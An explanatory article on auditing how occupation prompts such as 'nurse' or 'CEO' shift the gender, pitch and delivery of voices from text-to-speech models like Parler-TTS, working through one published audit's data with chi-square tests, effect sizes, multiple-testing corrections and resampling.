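# Occupational stereotypes in text-to-speech: how prompts such as "chef" or "CEO" change a synthetic voice, and how to audit it

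## How a written description becomes a voice

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written words into spoken audio for audiobooks, phone lines, games and voice assistants. For a long time, users chose a voice from a menu or a label such as "happy". Many current systems also accept a style prompt, a written instruction that describes how the voice should sound and is not read aloud. Some users describe the sound itself ("low, slow, a little hoarse"), while others name a role ("act like a nurse"). A style prompt that names a job without describing a sound is an occupation prompt. Researchers audit these prompts because the resulting voices can follow stereotypes about who does the job.

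Suppose a user generates the question "Have you seen my glasses?" twice, once with the style prompt "act like a chef" and once with "act like a CEO". The question, which doesn't suggest either job, opens one of the ten everyday texts that Kuan and Lee (2025) used in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, an early audit of occupation prompts. Neither prompt specifies a gender, age, accent, pitch, pace or emotion, but both recordings will have them. Any recording of speech has some speed and some accent, and most listeners will hear a man or a woman of roughly some age.

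A prompt that names only a role leaves much of the voice unspecified. *InstructTTSEval* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from film and television clips with three kinds of instruction: a list of acoustic features, a free description of the style, and a bare role or scenario, such as a nervous applicant in an interview. Huang and colleagues consider the role prompts closest to what non-experts would write. Human raters and Gemini, the Google model that scores the benchmark, agreed 87% of the time on whether a clip fitted a list of acoustic features and 71% of the time on whether it fitted a role. Even the original English recordings passed as a match for their own role descriptions only 67% of the time, compared with 96% for the feature lists. Part of that drop occurs because a language model wrote the role descriptions from captions without hearing the clips.

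### The two inputs and the path between them

A TTS system of this sort takes two text inputs, a transcript of the words to be spoken and a style prompt that describes how the voice should sound. The names of these inputs vary between products, which can confuse an auditor. In the sample code for Hugging Face's open model *Parler-TTS Mini v1*, for example, the variable called "prompt" contains the transcript, and the style prompt is in "description".

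The transcript influences delivery too. Hume AI's *Octave TTS Prompting Guide* (2025) tells users that angry text will sound angry, and advises them to match the text to the character, for example by giving a sports announcer a line about a goal. This is sensible advice for a game studio, but it ruins a comparison between jobs because the auditor can't tell whether the announcer sounds excited because of the role or the line about the goal.

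Parler-TTS follows a design from *Natural language guidance of high-fidelity text-to-speech with synthetic annotations* (Lyth and King, 2024). The style prompt first goes to a text encoder, a language model inside the TTS system. Parler-TTS uses Flan-T5-large, which *The Binding Effect* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists at 780 million parameters. The encoder converts each piece of the prompt into a long row of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts in ordinary writing tend to get similar rows.

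A second network, the speech generator, then produces the audio as a sequence of small codes. Lyth and King use 86 frames per second with nine codes in each. At every step the generator uses the transcript, the audio generated so far and the encoder's numbers. It uses the encoder's numbers through cross-attention, which gives some parts of the prompt more weight than others. A decoder converts the codes into a waveform. Because the generator samples each code from a set of probabilities, the same transcript and prompt can yield a different recording, and in some systems a different speaker, on each run.

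Flan-T5-large, the text encoder, was trained on large amounts of general text before it became part of a speech system. The numbers it passes to the generator can therefore include associations with "chef" or "CEO" that it learned from that text.

Newer systems arrange the parts differently. *MOSS-VoiceGenerator* (2026) uses a single language model, initialized from the weights of the general-purpose Qwen3, with no separate encoder. The model takes the description and transcript as one sequence and continues it with audio codes. *VoTSpeech* (2026) computes a voice from the instruction and places it before the transcript, so a role named in the instruction can determine the speaker's identity before the system processes any of the transcript. The system can still use the instruction afterwards to shape expression.

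### Learning from captioned recordings

To learn what "a deep voice" sounds like, a speech generator needs recordings paired with written descriptions. No large collection of this kind existed. Lyth and King wanted to use 45,000 hours of English audiobooks, which was too much for human annotators to describe, so they had software write the descriptions.

They labelled each recording with seven attributes. A predictive model supplied the gender, and a classifier trained on 53 accents supplied the accent. The other five attributes were measurements of the speaker's average pitch, how much the pitch varied within an utterance (a stand-in for monotone or animated speech), speaking rate, background noise and reverberation. They divided the range of each measurement into seven bins and gave each bin a short phrase. Hugging Face's *Data-Speech*, the scripts behind the Parler-TTS captions, describes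 speed on a scale from "very slowly" through "moderate speed" to "very fast". A language model then turned the phrases into sentences. "Female", "Hungarian", "fairly low pitch" and "very slowly" might become a description of a deep-voiced woman who speaks very slowly with a Hungarian accent.

For pitch, unlike speed, the scripts compare each speaker's average with that of other speakers of the same gender, so "low-pitched" means low for a woman or low for a man. A woman captioned "low-pitched" can easily have a higher voice than a man captioned "high-pitched".

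The attributes do not include occupation, age or emotion. Unless the model that wrote the captions added a job title by mistake, the generator was never trained on a recording labelled as a chef's. It does well on some of the attributes that the captions covered. When Lyth and King requested a particular gender, a classifier detected that gender in 94% of the test clips, although accents were correct only 68% of the time. Training gave the generator no correct example of "act like a chef", but it still produces a voice for that prompt, because the encoder turns any text into numbers and the generator responds to whatever in those numbers resembles the captions it was trained on.

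This holds for Parler-TTS but may not hold for every system. The prompt format in *VoiceDesigner* (2026) has a level for characters, including princesses, wizards and human roles, which earlier work had largely overlooked. The MOSS-VoiceGenerator team used speech from films and television drama and had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption the first 5,000 hours in free prose. Such captions are not limited to a fixed list of attributes, so they can include job titles, and the speakers in this kind of data include actors playing surgeons and waitresses. A model trained this way may have learned how screenwriters and casting directors think people in a given job sound.

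### Three kinds of system

What an occupation can change depends on how much of the voice is still open when the prompt arrives.

An open-voice system creates or picks the speaker from the prompt. Parler-TTS and MOSS-VoiceGenerator both do this by default. Changing "chef" to "CEO" in the prompt can change everything about the speaker, including apparent gender. The first measure is the female-voice share, the fraction of generated clips that a classifier or listeners classify as a woman's voice.

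In a fixed-voice system, the user or vendor chooses the speaker, and the prompt changes only the delivery. An auditor should therefore find the same share of female voices for every job, but this would not show that the system is free of stereotypes. Any stereotype will be in the pace, intonation or emotion. For example, the same woman's voice may sound brisk as a CEO and soothing as a nurse.

Many products offer both modes. Parler-TTS Mini v1 produces a random voice unless the description names one of the 34 speakers it learned, such as Jon or Lea. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) gives separate results for creating new voices and for changing a speaker's style while keeping their identity. The MOSS-VoiceGenerator team left Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-TTS out of their listening tests because both came with preset voices only. Google has since added voice creation to its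 Gemini line. An audit therefore has to record the mode as well as the product and version.

The third kind of system contains a prompt rewriter, a language model that turns a description of a person into a description of a voice before synthesis. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) uses a text-planning step to translate roles into concrete acoustic attributes for the generator. Hume AI's guide points users to an "Enhance" button that adjusts their prompt to suit the model. A rewriter can be added to an open-voice or a fixed-voice system, and it can introduce stereotypes in the text it writes. If it turned "CEO" into "a confident man in his fifties with a deep voice", the output would be skewed even if the generator followed that text perfectly. An auditor can count the "he"s and "she"s in the rewritten text without listening to any audio, but only if the vendor exposes that text. When the rewriting is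 hidden, the system looks like an ordinary open-voice system from the outside.

### What vendors tell users to write

Role prompts are an intended use of these products. ElevenLabs' *Voice Design*, a guide to creating voices from text, lists "Character / Profession" in its table of useful attributes, with businessman, farmer, politician, therapist and TV announcer among the examples. The guide also recommends stating gender and age near the start of the prompt, and its worked examples often do so in passing. The sample drill sergeant is a "he", and the word "businessman" specifies a gender. The model has few traits left to fill in when a user follows the full format, but nearly all of them when the user types only "therapist".

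Hume AI's February 2025 guide suggests a game show host, a boxing ring announcer and a jazz singer, and adds some description of the sound to most of them.

Google separates the choice of speaker from the style of delivery. In *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the documentation for Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and its cheaper Flash-Lite version, Google tells developers to keep age, gender and permanent accent changes out of the style field. Personas belong in a separate tool, also called Voice design, which makes a custom voice from a description. The page mentions personas and characters more than jobs, though "Narrator" appears as an example. A developer who wants a CEO will probably use Voice design, where the description determines the speaker. Typing "act like a CEO" into the style field with the preset voice Kore tests how the prompt changes the delivery of a fixed voice.

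Both companies save the voices users create. ElevenLabs generates three candidates per prompt, and the user keeps one. Google returns a voice ID that lasts for a year after its last use. A product may therefore run an occupation prompt once and use whichever voice results for every message it sends. For an audit of ElevenLabs, it makes sense to collect all three candidates, since the user's choice also reflects personal taste.

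### Describing the sound

Pitch is how high a voice sounds. It is measured as fundamental frequency (F0) in hertz, which in a human speaker is the number of times per second the vocal folds open and close. As a rough guide, adult men speak at 85 to 180 Hz and adult women at 165 to 255 Hz. The ranges overlap, and listeners also use resonance and intonation, so pitch alone does not determine which gender they hear.

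Speaking rate is the amount of speech per second. Lyth and King trim silence from both ends of a clip, then divide the number of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) by the length of what remains. Kuan and Lee also count syllables and words.

An emotion label is the category, such as happy, angry or neutral, that a classifier trained on labelled speech assigns to an audio clip based on how it sounds.

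Perceived authority is listeners' judgment of how much a speaker seems to be in charge or to know the subject, usually measured by averaging their ratings on a scale. People form such impressions even of speakers who do not exist. Both the words and the voice influence these impressions, so the experiment in *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (2026) varies text and speaking style independently. The same job can also involve different levels of authority, so the prompt "Act like a teacher" could reasonably produce different voices. In *A model of vocal persona* (2025), an interview study of 21 voice professionals, a singer who also teaches described using a clear tone, a steady pace and deliberate pauses in front of a university class, but trying to sound like a friend in private lessons.

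### Why one clip shows nothing

If the CEO clip sounds like a man and the chef clip like a woman, another run could reverse the two because the generator draws at random. A stereotyped shift is a change in the distribution of voices over many clips, toward a common belief about who does the job or how such people talk. This definition applies whether or not a user who asks for a role wants the change.

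Chen and colleagues write the quantity for gender as a probability, P(x): the share of clips generated from style prompt x that a classifier labels female, over repeated samples. The shift for a job is then

P(occupation prompt) − P(control prompt),

where the control prompt is an empty or neutral style prompt that shows what the model does when no job is named. The same subtraction works for average pitch or speaking rate. An average can also stay put while the spread shrinks, for instance if every CEO came out middle-aged and every chef could be anyone, and that too is a change in the distribution.

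A small batch of clips can be almost as misleading as a single clip. If a model produced male and female voices equally often, ten clips would still split seven to three or worse about one time in three. Chen and colleagues generated 100 clips per descriptor, which gives the female-voice share a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Kuan and Lee generated 500 clips per job, which reduces the margin to about 4 points. These margins assume that every clip is an independent draw. Clips that share a transcript or prompt wording are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

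The effect of a job title on a synthetic voice can only be judged against the voices the same model produces without a job in the prompt. In Chen and colleagues' tests of Parler-TTS Mini, "electrician" produced a female voice 63% of the time and "midwife" 97% of the time. Kuan and Lee found that Parler-TTS models can favour one gender even with no style prompt. So although 63% is above an even split, "electrician" may have raised the share of female voices, lowered it or left it unchanged.

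## Comparing an occupation prompt with a control, and testing the difference

Kuan and Lee measured how often four Parler-TTS models produced a female voice with and without a job in the prompt. They published the share of female voices for every prompt, so readers can redo the statistics and try other comparisons.

### The design

They put each of 109 occupations into five templates: "Act like a ...", "Take on the role of a ...", "Imagine yourself as a ...", "Think and respond like a ..." and "Do what a ... would do". They paired each prompt with ten transcripts and generated ten clips per pair, which makes 500 clips per occupation for each model and about 218,000 in total, not counting the controls. A classifier labelled each clip female or male.

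Some of the occupations came from WinoBias, a dataset for testing whether language models link pronouns to jobs by stereotype. Kuan and Lee got the rest by asking GPT-4o to list 100 occupations that people commonly stereotype by gender. The list is good for finding stereotypes, but it includes five kinds of editor and isn't a sample of the labour market.

Two of the models, Large v1 (2.2 billion parameters) and Mini v1 (880 million), share a training set. Mini v0.1 is an earlier model of the same size as Mini v1. Mini Expresso is Mini v0.1 fine-tuned on Expresso, a dataset of expressive speech.

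Kuan and Lee used the same ten transcripts for every job, so a difference between two jobs can't come from the words alone. They describe the transcripts as neutral, but two contain gendered pronouns. In one, a woman picks out a birthday gift for a man, and in the other, a man promises his kids a trip to the zoo. Another transcript mentions signing up for a cooking class, which is more likely to skew the results for "chef" than for "nurse".

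The control clips use the same transcripts, so if a pronoun shifts the voice by a constant amount, the shift cancels when an auditor subtracts one share from the other. The shift may not be constant, however, and gendered words in a transcript do steer some models. In *Who Gets the Mic?*, Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025) tested Bark, a TTS model that picks a speaker from the transcript when the user supplies no voice. Bark produced a male voice 89% of the time after an opening such as "My name is David", and a female voice 80% of the time after a woman's name. A speaker's own name is a much stronger cue than a pronoun for somebody else, so the effect on Parler-TTS is probably small, but rewriting two sentences would have ruled it out.

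The audit has three control groups:

- an empty style prompt (500 clips);
- four person prompts, which ask the model to act like a person, an ordinary person, an average person or a regular person (2,000 clips);
- ten neutral sentences about scenery, such as snow covering a landscape, in place of a style instruction (5,000 clips).

The controls show each model's default. They also help account for errors in the gender classifier, because a consistent bias towards one label affects both the control and occupation clips.

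### What the models produced

The table gives the female-voice share in percent. The rows for person prompts and neutral sentences are averages over the whole group.

| Style prompt | Large v1 | Mini v1 | Mini v0.1 | Mini Expresso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 75.7 | 71.4 | 12.2 | 20.8 |
| Person prompts | 81.1 | 72.8 | 10.1 | 32.7 |
| Neutral sentences | 78.9 | 82.6 | 18.5 | 63.7 |
| Midwife | 99.4 | 99.0 | 86.6 | 100.0 |
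| Nurse | 99.4 | 99.2 | 76.2 | 97.1 |
| Sheriff | 99.0 | 96.8 | 74.2 | 96.2 |
| CEO | 93.4 | 86.8 | 17.6 | 51.0 |
| Cook | 92.4 | 94.0 | 28.0 | 66.9 |
| Chef | 85.6 | 91.4 | 25.1 | 58.7 |
| Manager | 61.2 | 64.0 | 17.8 | 46.6 |
| Butcher | 31.0 | 54.0 | 12.8 | 46.4 |
| Fisherman | 10.4 | 50.4 | 15.4 | 39.1 |

With no prompt, Large v1 produces a woman's voice in three clips out of four, and Mini v0.1 in one out of eight. These defaults differ so much that Mini v0.1 prompted with "nurse" produces a woman's voice about as often as Large v1 with no prompt.

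On every model, "nurse" and "midwife" produce a higher share of female voices than any control average. So does "sheriff", which is hard to explain if the models simply copy stereotypes. "CEO" also goes against the stereotype on Large v1, where 93.4% of its voices are female, compared with 75.7% for no prompt. "CEO" produces female voices more often than "chef" on that model but less often on the other three. "Cook" produces them more often than "chef" on all four, though the gap is only about 3 percentage points on two of them.

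Chen and colleagues instead measure departures from 50%, because they treat an even split as the ideal for a model that has received no demographic cue. "Manager" on Large v1 produces 61.2% female voices, which leans female by that standard but male compared with the model's own default of 75.7%. An even split is a reasonable reference for judging whether users hear a balanced mix of voices, but an auditor needs the default to find out what the word "manager" changed.

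### The chi-square test by hand

To judge whether the gap between an occupation and a control is larger than chance would produce, Kuan and Lee used a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts with the counts one would expect if the prompt made no difference. For "nurse" on Mini v0.1, the shares of 76.2% and 12.2% correspond to these counts:

| | Female | Male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
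| No prompt | 61 | 439 | 500 |
| "Nurse" | 381 | 119 | 500 |
| Total | 442 | 558 | 1,000 |

If the prompt made no difference, both rows would have the same underlying rate. The best estimate of that rate is 442 out of 1,000, so each row should contain about 221 female and 279 male clips. The residual is the gap between the observed and expected counts, divided by the square root of the expected count:

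(381 − 221) / √221 = 160 / 14.87 = 10.8

This matches the published figure. The male count for "nurse" gives (119 − 279) / √279 = −9.6, and the residuals in the no-prompt row are the same as those in the "nurse" row with opposite signs. The squares of all four residuals add up to a chi-square of 415. If the prompt had no effect and the clips were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and a value as large as 415 would practically never occur.

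The published tables show one unsigned residual per comparison, and the cell's colour shows whether the voices lean female or male. Recalculating several of these residuals shows that the tables print the larger of the female and male values. For example, the 7.5 printed for "nurse" on Large v1 is the male residual, from 3 clips with men's voices where 62 were expected.

The rule that a residual greater than 2 is noteworthy doesn't apply to the residual used above. For example, "engineer" on Mini v1 differs significantly from no prompt, though its printed residual is only 1.2. *Your Chi-Square Test is Statistically Significant* (Sharpe, 2015) distinguishes this residual from an adjusted residual, which also takes the row and column totals into account. The cutoff of about 2 is for the adjusted residual, which is 20.4 for "nurse". The two are easy to confuse because some textbooks call the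 adjusted residual "standardized" and others use that name for the plain one.

### Why a bigger residual need not mean a bigger shift

Kuan and Lee treat the size of the residual as the strength of the bias, and shade their tables accordingly. But a residual also depends on the number of clips. The three control groups have different sizes, so the same occupation receives very different residuals. For "nurse" on Mini v0.1:

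| Control | Control clips | Gap from "nurse" | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 500 | 64 points | 10.8 |
| Person prompts | 2,000 | 66 points | 24.5 |
| Neutral sentences | 5,000 | 58 points | 24.1 |

The gap from the neutral sentences is the smallest of the three, but its residual is more than twice the residual for no prompt. Even if every control had a female share of exactly 12.2%, the residual would rise with the number of control clips, from 10.8 with 500 clips to 22.9 with 2,000 and 30.6 with 5,000.

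This happens because the expected count is calculated from the occupation and control clips pooled together. With 500 of each, the nurse clips make up half the pool and raise the expected count to 221. With 5,000 control clips, the nurse clips have little influence and the expected count falls to 90, so the observed count of 381 looks much more surprising.

An effect size measures how large the shift is, and adding clips only makes the estimate more precise. The simplest effect size is the difference in shares, 76.2% − 12.2% = 64 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way if the clips are independent.

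The odds ratio is another measure of the difference. With "nurse", the odds of a female voice are 381 to 119, or 3.2. With no prompt, they are 61 to 439, or 0.14. The ratio of the two is about 23. Sharpe gives the standard error of its logarithm as the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Here that is 0.17, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 16 to 32.

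Reporting both the percentage-point difference and the odds ratio is useful because they can rank jobs differently. On Large v1, "fisherman" lowers the female share by 65 points and "nurse" raises it by 24, but the default share is 75.7%, so no prompt could raise it by more than 24.3 points. "Nurse" has the larger effect on the odds of a female voice, multiplying them by 53, while "fisherman" divides them by 27. The 53 is very uncertain because it rests on three male clips, and its interval runs from about 17 to 169. If a job has no male clips, as with "midwife" on Mini Expresso, the odds ratio is infinite. A common fix is to add half a clip to each of the four counts.

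### How the control can reverse the verdict

On Mini Expresso, "CEO" produced a female voice 51.0% of the time. That is 30 points above the share with no prompt and 13 points below the average for the neutral sentences. Both gaps are significant. The choice of control therefore determines whether an auditor reports that "CEO" makes the voice female more often or, in line with the stereotype, less often.

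The same problem affects "fisherman", one of the paper's main examples, which Kuan and Lee describe as having a strong and consistent bias across all four models. It leans male against every control on Large v1 and Mini v1. On Mini Expresso, its 39.1% female share is significantly above both the no-prompt share and the person-prompt average, and it leans male only against the neutral sentences. On Mini v0.1, it has no significant male lean against any control and a small female lean against the person prompts. "Electrician", another job they describe as consistently male, yields 88.8% female voices on Mini v1, more than any of the three controls.

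One row of the full results is an accidental placebo test because it treats "regular person" as an occupation, although the phrase is also one of the four person prompts. On Mini Expresso, "regular person" produced 49.1% female voices and differed significantly from all three control groups, including the group that contains it. A significant result therefore can't by itself show that the voice changed because the prompt named a job, since almost any change of wording may shift the share of female voices.

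The share of female voices also varies widely among the neutral sentences. On Large v1, it was 37.4% for a sentence about the sun setting behind mountains and 96.6% for one about clouds parting to reveal an orange and pink sunset, though neither mentions a person. The control figure of 78.9% is the average of these two sentences and eight others, so it doesn't show this spread of nearly 60 points.

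An auditor can use that spread as a reference. On Large v1, three of the ten neutral sentences produced more female voices than "CEO" did, so the 93.4% female share for "CEO" isn't unusual for that model, even though it is significantly above the no-prompt share. Only "fisherman", "butcher" and "barber" fall below the lowest neutral sentence. On Mini v0.1, the highest neutral sentence reaches 34.2%, so "nurse", "midwife" and "sheriff" are far outside the range. These findings are much more robust than the CEO result.

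Person prompts are probably the best main control, because "act like a person" differs from "act like a CEO" only in the noun. The scenery sentences don't describe a speaker, and an empty prompt may be an odd input for a model trained on captioned recordings. But four person prompts are too few. On Mini Expresso, "average person" yields 14.6% female voices and "regular person" 49.1%, although the phrases mean nearly the same thing. A better audit would use a dozen or more such prompts, fixed before any audio is generated, and report both where each job falls within their spread and how far it is from their average.

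The baseline is no easier to establish when the job appears in the spoken text. Puhach and colleagues gave Bark first-person sentences about 26 jobs and measured its default share of female voices on ten neutral texts. Most texts produced up to 30% female voices, but encyclopedia passages about Welsh schools and a sea slug produced more. The researchers first used 29% as the default, the share from a standard phonetics text called the Rainbow Passage. They then ran a regression that also accounted for names in the text and chosen voices, and adopted its estimate of about 45%. A job with 40% female voices would lean female by the first figure and male by the second.

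### False alarms from many tests

With 109 occupations, four models and three controls, the design allows 1,308 tests. At the 5% level, about 65 of them would be significant even if no occupation had any effect. The main table alone, which covers 27 selected occupations, has 302 significant results out of 324, where chance would account for about 16. So chance can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain some of the weak results an auditor might pick out for a single job.

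The tests also share data, because all 109 occupations on a model are compared with the same 500 no-prompt clips. If that batch happened to contain too few female voices, every occupation would look slightly more female than it is, and the resulting false positives would occur together and in the same direction. A larger control batch reduces this risk.

The strictest common remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,308 tests, the threshold becomes about 0.00004, and chi-square has to exceed roughly 17 instead of 3.84. "Nurse" on Mini v0.1 has a chi-square of 415, so it remains significant. "Manager" on Mini v1, whose share is 7 points below the no-prompt control, has a chi-square of about 6 and is no longer significant. For that model and control, the smallest significant drop rises from about 6 points to about 12.

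If an auditor wants a list of jobs worth a closer look, it is usually more practical to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged results. The standard method uses each comparison's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the prompt had no effect. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/1,308, the second with 2 × 0.05/1,308, and so on, then keeps everything up to the last one that falls below its threshold. *VIBE* (2026), an audit of how a speaker's voice changes the responses of audio-language models, applies such a correction across 60 comparisons. Its results also show that a larger effect is not always statistically significant. On one task, a model with an accent-bias score of 2.97 passed the corrected threshold, while another with a score of 4.04 did not.

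Repeating the experiment is another good check. Puhach and colleagues generated ten clips for each job sentence and counted a job as leaning towards a gender if at least seven clips had that gender. Nine of the 26 jobs leaned, which is about the one in three expected by chance if Bark chose male and female voices equally often for every job. In a second run, seven jobs leaned the same way again, including "CEO" and "cook", both towards women. Chance would produce only one or two such repeats if every job had an even split. However, the job sentences produced about 60% female voices on average, and at that rate chance would produce about four. The second run is therefore evidence that some of the seven leans are real, but it doesn't show which ones.

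### Clips that share a template or transcript

A chi-square test assumes that the 500 clips are independent, but they come from only five templates and ten transcripts. If the prompt "Do what a manager would do" happens to produce many male voices, that tendency affects all 100 clips made with it, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, studied the same issue in tests of language models, where several questions often concern one passage. He recommends a clustered standard error, which adds a term to the ordinary standard error for how much results within a group vary together. On one reading test, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. It was almost twice as large on a set of maths problems translated into several languages, which resembles one transcript spoken under several prompts.

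The speech data have a similar problem because clips that share a template or transcript are not independent. For "nurse" on Mini v0.1, the margin of error would be 3.7 points if all the clips were independent. Kuan and Lee also calculated margins of 7.4 points from the variation between templates and 8.7 points from the variation between transcripts. The 64-point shift is much larger than either margin.

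The result for "manager" on Large v1 is less secure. Its share is 14.5 points below the no-prompt share, and the ordinary chi-square test gives a p-value below one in a million. But the margin of error based on templates is 12 points, compared with about 4 if the clips are treated as independent. With the wider margins, the p-value rises to between 0.02 and 0.08, depending on how the intervals were calculated, which is borderline even before correcting for multiple tests.

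Small changes in a template's wording can greatly alter a bias score. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates of earlier bias tests for language models without changing their meaning. Depending on the task, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. Speech audits may be just as sensitive to wording. For "electrician", Kuan and Lee found 63% female voices on Parler-TTS Large and 89% on Mini v1. Chen and colleagues, using ten other templates and their own transcripts, found the reverse order, with 86% on Large and 63% on Mini. Differences in transcripts, classifiers or model versions may have contributed, so it isn't certain that the wording was the cause.

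An auditor can account for shared templates and transcripts by resampling them, a method called bootstrapping. The auditor draws five templates at random from the original five, with repeats allowed, and ten transcripts in the same way, then uses the clips from those combinations to re-estimate the gap between the occupation and the control. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the estimates serve as the interval. Each draw should use the same transcripts for both prompts. Miller recommends this pairing when two models answer the same questions, because whatever makes a question easy or hard for both cancels out of the difference. Here, it would cancel the effect of a transcript that favours female voices under every prompt.

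Resampling can't make up for having only five templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual error bars, which assume a bell curve, when a test has fewer than a few hundred datapoints. An audit may have 500 clips, but it has only five datapoints on whether a result would hold with other wordings. Suppose an auditor compares "act like a manager" with "act like a person", then does the same for the other four templates, and all five pairs shift towards men. If each pair were equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift in the same direction 2 times in 32, or about 6% of the time, so even this result would not be significant at the 5% level.

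Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the generator's choices are, to reduce noise, because the auditor then measures a different behaviour. In the extreme case, a model that gives nurses a woman's voice 76% of the time might do so every time, and the audit would exaggerate what users hear at the normal setting. Kuan and Lee left the temperature at 1.0.

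A better way to gain precision is to use more prompt wordings and fewer repeats. Extra repeats of the same prompt and transcript average out only the generator's randomness, not the variation between wordings, and they add little after the first few. Twenty-five templates, ten transcripts and two repeats also make 500 clips per job and need the same amount of computing, but they give the auditor five times as many wordings to generalize from.

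## Measuring pitch, speaking rate and emotion

An auditor has to measure pitch, speaking rate and emotion to find out whether a job title changes the delivery as well as the speaker's apparent gender. Software does most of the measuring because 218,000 clips are too many for people to listen to.

### The gender classifier

The classifier in Kuan and Lee's audit builds on wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns general patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings. The classifier's developers then trained it on four labelled collections of human speech, including telephone recordings. It scores each clip on three labels: female, male and child. Kuan and Lee ignored the child label because it almost never appeared.

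To check the classifier, three people each labeled 400 clips as female or male, 100 from each of the four Parler-TTS models. Their majority verdict differed from the classifier's label on 9 clips, five in one direction and four in the other, an error rate of 2.3% (95% interval about 1% to 4%). The paper also reports 97.8% agreement among the three listeners, but this is probably the agreement between their majority verdict and the classifier, which is also 97.8% (391 of 400). It isn't clear how often the listeners disagreed with each other.

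Classifier errors make a shift look slightly smaller if their rates are the same for every prompt. If the classifier correctly labels a share *s* of women's voices and a share *c* of men's voices, the measured gap between two prompts is the true gap multiplied by *s* + *c* − 1. Here that factor is about 0.95, so a true gap of 67 points would appear as 64. Errors can create a gap where none exists only if their rates differ between prompts.

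The human check can't rule out such errors, because all 400 clips were generated without a style prompt. Mini v0.1 produces a woman's voice only 12% of the time without a prompt, so the listeners probably heard about a dozen women's voices from that model, compared with the 381 it produced with the "nurse" prompt.

Chen and colleagues checked their wav2vec 2.0 classifier on 1,330 clips made with style prompts, from two Parler-TTS models and two other systems. It agreed with human perception 95% of the time. A 5% error rate can't explain a shift of 64 points, but it could explain much of a 5-point shift if the errors cluster on particular jobs. The check included only about ten clips for each descriptor or combination of descriptors, which is too few to show whether the errors cluster this way.

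A classifier with two labels also hides any change towards voices of ambiguous gender, and Kuan and Lee's listeners had only the same two options. The scores behind the labels contain more information. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Instruction TTS Gender Bias Calibration Using Model-Adaptive Steering*, compare the female and male scores and discard the child score, so even a clip that sounds most like a child counts as female or male. But they also count the clips with a female probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An auditor who records the share of these borderline clips can detect when a job makes voices more ambiguous without changing the share of female voices.

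### The pitch tracker

A pitch tracker divides a recording into short slices and estimates how many times per second the waveform repeats in each. Silence and voiceless sounds such as "s" don't repeat regularly, so the auditor has to leave those slices out. *Do You Hear What I Mean?* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how well TTS systems follow style prompts, used a neural pitch tracker called CREPE and averaged its estimates over each clip.

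Pitch trackers sometimes report half or double the true frequency, especially when a voice is creaky. A woman's voice at 210 Hz can then register as 105 Hz, well within the male range. The median is a safer summary of a clip than the average, because halving in a tenth of the slices lowers the average by about 10 Hz but hardly moves the median.

Kuan and Lee did not measure pitch, so their audit can't show whether a female "nurse" has a higher voice than a female "engineer".

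### Separating gender mix from pitch within each gender

Average pitch can rise because more of the clips have women's voices, because the voices within each gender are higher, or both. Let *p* be the female-voice share, *W* the average pitch of the clips with women's voices and *M* the average pitch of the clips with men's voices. The average over all clips is

*p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *M*.

Suppose that men's voices average 120 Hz and women's 210 Hz, with or without a job in the prompt. On Mini v0.1, the female-voice share is 12.2% with no prompt and 76.2% with "nurse". The averages are then

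- no prompt: 0.122 × 210 + 0.878 × 120 = 131 Hz
- "nurse": 0.762 × 210 + 0.238 × 120 = 189 Hz

The average pitch rises by about 58 Hz because more of the voices are female. Neither women's nor men's voices are higher than before, so reporting that "nurse" raises pitch by 58 Hz would only restate the gender result in other units.

If the averages within each gender change too, the total change has two parts. With 0 for the control and 1 for the occupation prompt, they are

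- gender mix: (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × (*W*₀ − *M*₀)
- within gender: *p*₁ × (*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) × (*M*₁ − *M*₀)

The two parts can have opposite signs. On Large v1, "CEO" raises the female-voice share from 75.7% to 93.4%, which would add about 16 Hz under the same assumed averages. If "CEO" also lowered both women's and men's voices by 10 Hz, average pitch would still rise by about 6 Hz, and an auditor who looked only at the average would miss the deeper voices.

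Listeners hear pitch in ratios, so semitones are a better unit than hertz for the within-gender part. A drop of 10 Hz is 1.5 semitones for a man at 120 Hz but only 0.8 for a woman at 210 Hz. Written descriptions can't replace these measurements, because "high" may mean high for the speaker's gender, as it does in the Parler-TTS captions. The rating guide in *CycleSpeech* (2026) also allows phrases such as "female high pitch".

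The split depends on accurate gender labels. If a prompt makes women's voices deeper and the classifier mistakes the deepest of them for men's, part of the within-gender shift will show up as a change in gender mix. Human labels for the borderline clips would reduce this problem. Averages are also unreliable for small groups, such as the three clips with men's voices for "nurse" on Large v1.

In a fixed-voice system, *p* doesn't change, so all of the pitch change is within gender. The same formula works for average speaking rate or the share of happy clips, with those values in place of average pitch.

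### Speaking rate

Kuan and Lee transcribed each clip with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, and divided the numbers of words, syllables and phonemes in the transcript by the clip's duration. They don't mention trimming silence, which can greatly lower the measured rate in short clips. A 15-word sentence spoken in 4.2 seconds has a rate of 3.6 words per second, but an extra second of silence at the end reduces it to 2.9. Lin and colleagues trimmed the silence at both ends of their clips.

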